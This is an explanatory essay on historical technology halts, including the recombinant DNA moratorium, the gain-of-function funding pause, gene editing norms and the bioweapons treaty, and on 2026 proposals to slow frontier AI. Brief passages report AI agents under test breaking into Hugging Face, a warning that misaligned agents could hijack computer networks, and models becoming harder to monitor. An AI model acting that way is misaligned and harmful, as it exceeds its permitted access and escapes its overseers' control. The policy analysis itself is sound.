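By 2015, Altman had concluded that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If he was right, outside restraint might change who builds AI but couldn't prevent its development. History provides a partial test of his conclusion, because scientists and governments have several times held back work that others wanted to do.

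### How common restraint is

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people routinely leave valuable technologies alone. She listed about ten kinds of technology that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to cool the planet). American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

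Useful technologies can also go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

Grace doesn't claim that all this caution was wise, and the strep A ban looks like a serious mistake. She also says she is guessing at the economic value of the items. For example, she includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but wonders whether some of them aren't useful.

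She also questions whether AI developers are in an arms race. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. Otherwise, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. On average, a player who builds alone loses 1, two who both build lose 6 each, and one who holds back while the other builds loses 10. If neither builds, neither loses anything, so each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

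With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace says she made up the numbers. But Fudenberg and Koh later found a similar middle range in a more detailed model, which also supports the idea that a race can depend on expectations.

### The halt on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who worked on such viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called him to object, and Berg eventually dropped the experiment.

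Berg held back alone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how his restraint gave an opening to Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco. They worked with bacterial genes instead, and in 1973 one of Berg's students joined them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg was upset at losing the credit for the first cloning of animal genes, but his other work with the virus helped him win a Nobel Prize in 1980.

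These successes alarmed other biologists. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

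According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. A small laboratory could probably have done the experiments without outsiders noticing. But academic scientists usually work to publish, and publishing would have exposed the breach.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the halt with rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. These assigned each experiment a level of containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

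The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its restrictions on recombinant DNA research in late 1978. The National Library of Medicine says experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, while *Scientific slop*, an October 2026 paper on AI and genomics, says scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted". Both explanations are plausible. Biologists had recently learned that bacteria lack the machinery to use many animal genes in their natural form, which was a good scientific reason to relax the restrictions. By then they were also racing to clone the gene for human insulin.

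Yi shows how early commercial interests appeared. Cohen gave Stanford a formal description of his invention in June 1974, a month before the letter he had signed was published, and the university applied for a patent that November, during the halt. Boyer, who had also signed, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The following year, a researcher in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them.

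Genentech legally avoided the guidelines' restrictions on natural human DNA by assembling an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines changed the company's method but did not keep it out of the business. The complete halt lasted only seven months and ended before anyone could sell a product, so it was never tested against strong commercial pressure.

### Who decided what to discuss at Asilomar

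Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of self-regulation, but critics object that it let scientists choose which dangers to consider. David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technology in weapons. The organizers did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had suggested discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research.

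Sheila Jasanoff and two co-authors argue in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists in such cases begin by reducing the question to the risks they know best, and that they decide which forms of governance a society may consider "under the guise of responsible self-regulation". Berg's later explanation, quoted in *Trust in Science*, gives this some support. He said researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They could also have been sincerely worried about safety.

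In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the Asilomar conference may have made scientists less able to consider the public's concerns about new technologies. *Taking responsibility*, another article for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually led people to distrust them.

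The narrow agenda also had advantages. A meeting of less than four days could hardly have settled the ethics of redesigning people, but the participants did agree on rules that laboratories could follow. Scientists also lost some control to local governments. Bills to regulate the research failed in Congress, but *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how local laws multiplied around Boston even as fears of the technology faded. Academics resented these laws, while biotechnology companies and their investors rather welcomed them because they made it easier to predict what the authorities would allow.

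The critics' objection applies at least as strongly to AI founders who write their own safety frameworks. A framework that sets limits on a model's hacking ability does not address who should decide whether to build the model. Most of the scientists at Asilomar were protecting their freedom to do research, whereas a founder who sets the limits is also protecting sales.

### The pause on virus-enhancement funding

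Some virologists make viruses more dangerous or contagious to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. People usually call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year.

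Accidents in American government laboratories revived the issue in 2014. Workers handled anthrax bacteria that they wrongly thought were dead, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. A group of scientists called for a halt to the most dangerous virus experiments until someone had properly weighed the risks. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air.

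The US pause on funding gain-of-function research initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals case by case. The government could easily enforce the pause because it was paying for the work, but the pause didn't apply to laboratories using private or foreign money.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH allowed the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to continue a project that made hybrid bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, because it judged that the pause did not apply. Critics have disputed that decision ever since. A pause on "dangerous" AI training would cause similar disputes, and the companies would know much more about the borderline cases than the officials judging them.

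### The norm against heritable gene editing

One of the subjects that Baltimore had excluded at Asilomar became urgent after 2012, when a technique called CRISPR made gene editing much cheaper and easier. If doctors edit an embryo, the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children. In 2015 prominent biologists and ethicists, including Berg and Baltimore, called for a halt to such editing in people. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha replied in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (2015) that a halt declared by experts was no substitute for a wider public debate. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

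In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Several American researchers had known about his plans and kept quiet. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The norm survived the breach, and no other scientist seems to have openly followed his example. About 70 countries prohibit the practice. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. But a government would have to wait decades for any advantage. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested instead, so demand for editing has been small.

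American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025, and Altman is a backer of one of them, Preventive. The company says it wants to establish whether the technique can be safe before anyone uses it to create a child. If it shows that the technique is safe, the norm against creating gene-edited children will be harder to maintain than it was after He Jiankui's experiment.

### The ban on biological weapons

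Biological weapons, the other subject Baltimore excluded, were already covered by a treaty. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, credits much of the treaty to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and was a friend of Henry Kissinger. In November 1969 President Nixon surprised the world by ending the American program and ordering the destruction of its weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

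The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It took effect in March 1975, a month after scientists met at Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors to check that countries complied.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Cobb notes that it had started a project to make weapons with recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the program defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

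Nixon took a fairly small risk when he gave up biological weapons unilaterally, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also unreliable in battle, and cheap enough that poorer countries might have copied them. Even so, Soviet leaders evidently thought they could gain something by cheating. Governments that expect very capable AI to decide wars would give up far more by slowing down, and might have nothing comparable to fall back on if a rival cheated.

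### The four cases compared

The numbers of possible violators in this table are rough judgments, since nobody counted them at the time.

| | Recombinant DNA | Virus enhancement | Heritable gene editing | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for restraint? | Leaders of the field | Scientists, then the White House | Biologists and ethicists, then many governments | Scientists such as Meselson, then governments |
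| How many could have defied it? | Probably dozens of laboratories | Few with federal money, more without it | Probably hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Dozens of countries |
| How visible was defiance? | Low until publication | High for federal grants, lower elsewhere | Low until someone announced a birth | Very low, with no inspections |
| What did people give up? | Months of research, with few products in sight | Grants and scientific results | A small market, so far | A weapon, though the main powers had nuclear ones |
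| How long did it hold? | Seven months, then rules that NIH relaxed from 1978 | Just over three years | Since 2015, with one known breach | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| What ended it? | Agreement on safety rules | Case-by-case review | Still in force | Still in force |

Both complete halts ended when people agreed on a procedure for going ahead. A pause meant to give people time to write rules should end that way, and the DNA researchers used their seven months well. The two open-ended restraints have lasted much longer, but people secretly broke both.

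### Did anyone give up much money?

The best reply to Grace is that none of the four cases involved giving up a large, profitable business. AI Impacts has looked for harder cases. It uses the term "resisted technological temptation" for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others.

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from three of them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, using research by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

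- *Geoengineering* might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- *Nuclear power* has faced bans in countries such as Italy, and in the United States safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- *Human challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month. Nobody ran one until several vaccines had already won approval.

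These sums are enormous, but it is often unclear who would have received the money. A country that cooled the planet could not charge everyone else for it. Vaccine makers might have earned little extra by finishing a month or two sooner, since demand would have lasted. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show people resisting a strong temptation. The evidence is also thinner than the length of Grace's list suggests, because AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes eleven other plausible examples that the group has not investigated.

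Nuclear power is the best example of a technology that was slowed despite commercial incentives to build it. Companies wanted to sell reactors, and Korzekwa estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with nuclear power. Public opposition still held the industry back for decades, though unevenly. France built many reactors, while Italy banned them. The comparison with AI is limited because electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a better model.

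AI also pays off faster. A commenter on the online essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find AI harder to restrain than nuclear power, because a company can train and release a model within a year and may break even a few years later. The personal fortunes are larger too. Brockman has a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, whereas Cohen told colleagues in 1975 that he would gain nothing personally from the DNA patent.

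### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

Frontier AI most resembles recombinant DNA in that its leading developers know each other and have warned about their own work, as molecular biologists did in their 1974 letter. There are also far fewer frontier companies than there were DNA laboratories, which should make agreement easier. But no funding agency has the power over these companies that NIH had over the laboratories, since they can raise money from customers and investors. Suppliers of advanced chips and computing capacity might exert similar power if a government required them to.

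The pause on virus research shows how quickly a government can act when it funds the work. Most frontier AI development is privately funded, so officials would need a law or an enforceable agreement to stop it.

Gene editing shows that a norm can survive one breach, at least when the breach directly affects only a few people. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, even a rule that nearly everyone obeyed might fail. Software is also easy to copy. Anyone who steals a trained model can use it at once if they have enough computing power, whereas He Jiankui could not have given other clinics a finished product to use the next day.

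Informal restraint can collapse suddenly, as it did in geoengineering research. A norm discouraged scientists from studying the subject for about three decades, until the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI researchers would find it harder to create a similar norm now, because many have already built careers in AI.

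Slowing the sale of AI products might also hold back AI less than slowing reactor construction held back nuclear power. Engineers usually learn to build reactors more cheaply by building many of them, so opposition that prevented construction also kept costs high. But an AI company can learn a great deal by using an unreleased model in its own research, and a rule that covered only public releases would not restrict that work.

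Biological weapons are the closest parallel to military rivalry over AI, and the least encouraging. The Soviet Union could hide its program partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Frontier AI currently depends on huge data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity, which are much harder to hide. But AI Impacts points out that a data center training an AI model can be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Satellites could help inspectors find the buildings, but they would still need access to the computers to know what was running on them.

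## Proposals to slow AI development, and the objections

People who want AI to develop more slowly have asked for everything from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. They mostly agree that the companies should not set the pace by themselves, but disagree about what to slow, who should enforce the limit, and what would have to happen before the companies could speed up again.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

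In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the main developers, with governments imposing it if the companies didn't act quickly, according to the letter as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). No major laboratory stopped. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that the letter left out most of the technical detail and didn't explain where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so six months without larger training runs might have had little effect on the company.

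A statement of October 2025, whose signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, and "strong public buy-in". Anyone who wanted to build it would therefore have to persuade scientists and the public first, whereas with a six-month pause, the people who wanted to extend the pause would have to make the case.

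The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for an international effort, with US support, to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need.

By then company leaders were making proposals too. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported in June that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary. The same month, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed safety tests. He had previously asked mainly for disclosure because, he explained, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them.

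In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," as quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He wanted embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. In November he turned this into five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe in detail:

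- *Risk assessments.* Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
- *Tests and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in areas such as biology and hacking. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
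- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- *Pacing.* Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no figures for the thresholds.

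The law would cover only frontier companies. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each capability threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better models. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

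News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model might therefore become much better at hacking by reasoning for longer without crossing any threshold. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits.

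A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could also be forcibly dissolved, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

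With penalties like these, the bill's definitions matter a lot. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included any AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Existing models already match people at many tasks, so that wording might have outlawed products on sale. The sponsors' 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed people across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The bill separately bans "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive people, which, taken literally, could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

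| Proposal | What it would slow | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if they failed to act | The date |
| Statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Indefinitely | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet, but it asks for tools to slow automated AI research | Not stated | An international effort with US support | Not stated |
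| Amodei, September 2026 | Improvements in frontier capability | He hopes to gain a year or two | Companies at first, checked by evaluators, with government help | Safety work catching up |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of new models to build their successors, and models that outrun safety | 60 to 90 days per model, or until it meets safety standards | A government agency | The end of the wait, or proof of safety |
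| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress beyond capability thresholds | Until safeguards are sufficient | Not stated | Proof of safeguards |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and advanced AI for now | Permanently for superintelligence | A new federal department | Nothing for the ban, and new rules for the pause |

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could last years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At that speed, the bill would stop advanced AI development for two and a half years.

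### Four premises

The authors of these proposals want different things, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. The danger grows when AI's capabilities advance faster than safety work.
2. People would use extra time to make AI safer.
3. Companies can't slow down enough by themselves.
4. Governments can make and enforce a rule that binds all of them.

An objection to one premise may not apply to the others. For example, someone who fears AI may still oppose a slowdown because she thinks companies would waste the time or that no rule would work.

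### Are the dangers ordinary engineering problems?

OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, which gives some support to the claim that danger grows with capability. A company that improved its models but not its monitoring would then become less safe. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, powerful agents with the wrong aims might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is too early to tell whether he was right.

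Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards AI's dangers as engineering problems that companies solve by building things, testing them and fixing what fails. A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, but he could still be right. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

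But engineering problems can take years to solve. Aircraft makers test a new airliner for a long time before it carries passengers, and they can learn from a crash because the damage is contained. Huang's view is reassuring about failures that are limited and easy to notice, but much less so about a fault that stays hidden in a model until companies everywhere depend on it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people take much longer to adopt an invention than to make it. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

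But slow adoption gives people less protection from accidents during development. No business had adopted the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. Resilience helped in that case, since Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, but relying on resilience means assuming that victims will notice and recover from attacks.

### Who has to prove their case?

Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass makes an argument that doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe. He describes a senior government adviser who wanted to let AI spread and pass laws against specific harms as they appeared. The adviser considered this humble and conservative, but Littlejohn thinks humility should lead to the opposite policy.

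Littlejohn argues that AI companies should have to show that the radical change they propose is worth the risk. He draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, who thought it much easier to break an institution than to rebuild it. On this view, the burden of proof falls on those proposing a radical change, because nobody can foresee its results and some of the losses may be permanent. Burke was following Richard Hooker, a sixteenth-century theologian who told the Puritans that they bore the burden of proof because they wanted to destroy something already in force. Littlejohn considers the change AI companies are proposing far more radical.

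The argument leaves open how much proof is enough. Nobody could have shown in advance that electricity would do more good than harm. Leaving things as they are can also hurt people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug AI helped design. A new federal department with the power to dissolve companies would also be a radical change, so Burke's followers might want its supporters to justify it first.

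Littlejohn's case is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to undo. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice to teenagers, and lawmakers can then ban others like it, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once thieves have copied it.

Littlejohn doesn't think anyone can simply stop AI, but he wants it to slow down so that laws and customs have time to adjust, even if the models behave exactly as their developers intend. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that the speed of a change often matters as much as its direction. Polanyi was writing about the enclosure of common land in England, which the Tudor kings slowed but did not prevent. Amodei's speed limit might not give laws and customs much more time, because a company could sell a model to the public while waiting to use it in research.

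### What extra time would buy

Amodei expects safety researchers to use extra time well because they can now study powerful models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But researchers trying to make AI more capable can study the same models. The 2023 letter called on companies to spend the six-month pause developing shared safety rules, but they could have spent it improving their algorithms instead.

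Much therefore depends on what ends the slowdown. A company that has to show it can monitor a model before it builds a better one has a reason to work on monitoring, which a fixed end date would not give it. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once the new department had rules and a review process, even if safety research had made no progress. Companies would then need approval to release anything advanced.

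OpenAI already sets itself a condition of this kind. In September, Altman said that the company now writes "safety cases" before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to improve a model greatly, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. OpenAI judges its own cases, which weakens the condition.

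One common objection to a pause is that if companies stop training large models but keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumed in his model, then after a year's pause companies could train a model with four times as much as before. Safety researchers would lose the chance to find problems in the models that were skipped. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, writing that reaching AGI sooner would leave less of a "compute overhang". OpenAI has since planned enormous data centers, which would make any overhang larger.

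This objection is stronger against a single long pause than against Amodei's repeated short waits. On the same assumption, computing power would grow by about 26% in 60 days and 41% in 90. Regulators could also make companies increase the size of their training runs gradually after a pause. Investors might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. The draft bill from Sanders' office that quotes the 2023 letter would go further by halting construction of AI data centers. Even if the jump happens, it probably takes AI no further than it would have gone without the pause. Those who raise the objection have shown that a sudden catch-up is dangerous, but the delay could still have been useful.

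Delaying AI would also mean more deaths if AI could have prevented them. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist hoping to treat major diseases, cites AI's benefits as one reason he opposes a pause. As a rough illustration, if very capable AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points. People who think there is no such chance, or that a delay would only postpone the disaster, will see only the additional deaths.

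The calculation also exaggerates what people would lose, because most of these proposals would let doctors and scientists keep using existing models. Casar said his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But people would lose more from a pause of two and a half years than from a few waits of 90 days, and the history of the strep A vaccine ban suggests that a delay can outlast the reasons for it.

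### Why not leave it to the companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that paused work in 2026, both say they want common rules, and OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow. In a 3 September release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their AI became too dangerous. It said that neither they nor Anthropic had taken meaningful steps to act on such promises. That was too harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, since each had announced in August that it had paused some of its training, though Anthropic had also dropped part of its promise in February.

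Altman is the most optimistic about voluntary action. He said in September that companies could start earning the public's trust without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. A company can write safety cases or admit evaluators on its own. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so a joint promise to postpone new models could get them into legal trouble. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. In July Altman himself worried that a slowdown might look like collusion.

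Amodei argues that even widespread voluntary restraint would not be enough, because one company that refused could endanger everyone. This is a good argument if a single model could do catastrophic harm, but if the likely harms are smaller, restraint by most companies would still prevent most of them. Casar made a simpler argument, telling reporters that letting companies follow commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

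### China and the problem of checking

A rule that binds every American company might still leave the United States restraining itself alone. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would begin immediately.

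The objection creates a problem for Amodei too. He would like to gain a year or two, but he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would lose a year of progress. That would erase even a twelve-month lead if Chinese companies carried on as before.

Chinese developers might not be able to overtake American companies that slowed down, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to restrict their access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote use of data centers, and to prevent theft and unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei admits, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

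But restrictions on China may discourage the cooperation that Amodei also wants. Ben Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Beijing denounced Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook". The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of the basic inspections that Representative Ro Khanna has called for.

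Inspectors would find some of these limits much easier to check than others. Very large training runs need data centers, which are hard to hide, but Amodei's speed limit depends on how a company's researchers use a model after they have trained it. Inspectors would need internal records to tell whether someone had used it to improve the next model on day 40 of a 90-day wait. Embedded evaluators might notice that at an American company, but China seems unlikely to admit foreign ones. Rules that target self-improvement more precisely may therefore be harder to include in a treaty.

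The danger from China is an argument only against a slowdown that excludes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply to a pause of that kind.

### Rules that suit the companies already in front

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's law would let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone who couldn't afford a large legal team, according to Freedom Bunker. Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in start-ups, complained with Andreessen in 2024 that large companies use regulation to block smaller competitors. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner against technology monopolies, shares the worry but has very different politics. When the European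 Union considered making websites filter uploads for copyright violations, he argued that Google could afford the filters but its smaller rivals could not.

Altman accepts part of this. He said in July that some people might be using real risks, consciously or not, to argue for keeping control of AI in a few hands. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out with weights that anyone can download, Dean Ball, who leads strategic foresight at OpenAI, said that such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. Laboratories with that worry have a commercial reason to support limits on their rivals' models.

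Amodei's rules would probably not apply to a company like Argil, because they cover only frontier developers. The burden would fall on a start-up that wanted to become one. Such a company would already be spending so much on training that the price of an audit might not matter much, but delays could. A badly written threshold would also favor companies that had already passed it, if they could keep selling their models while newcomers waited for approval. The mandatory wait, however, would mostly hurt whoever had just built the best model.

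Fewer competitors might even make the race safer, as Dziuda and her colleagues found in their model. But Altman considers concentrated power one of the two great dangers of AI, alongside humanity losing control. Lawmakers could reduce both dangers somewhat by applying the same tests to every company above a threshold, including established ones, and by paying for newcomers' audits. Neither measure would stop large companies from lobbying over where to set the threshold.

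### Who checks the regulators?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. These officials could abuse that power. In the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's AI, for example, the power to forbid training would have been a much stronger threat than the supply chain label.

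Regulators might also fail because they often lack the information they need, which Amodei concedes can make rules both burdensome and useless. In aviation, which he uses as a comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. AI regulators would probably depend even more on the companies they oversee.

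These are good reasons to limit what regulators can do without explanation. Amodei wants them to follow clear procedures before they block anything, and Congress could also require published reasons, quick appeals and independent judges. Sanders and Casar would give their department a board of expert advisers, but their proposal combines vague definitions with extreme penalties, which is worrying. Officials could decide what counts as deceiving people and then dissolve a company for it, which would give them enormous power over the industry.

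Unchecked power is still a problem if companies make the decision, since Zuckerberg or Musk would then make some of the same decisions without having to give reasons. A court can overturn an official's mistaken ban, and the company loses some time. If a company mistakenly goes ahead with a dangerous model, a court may only be able to award damages afterwards.

### Too slow for some, too fast for others

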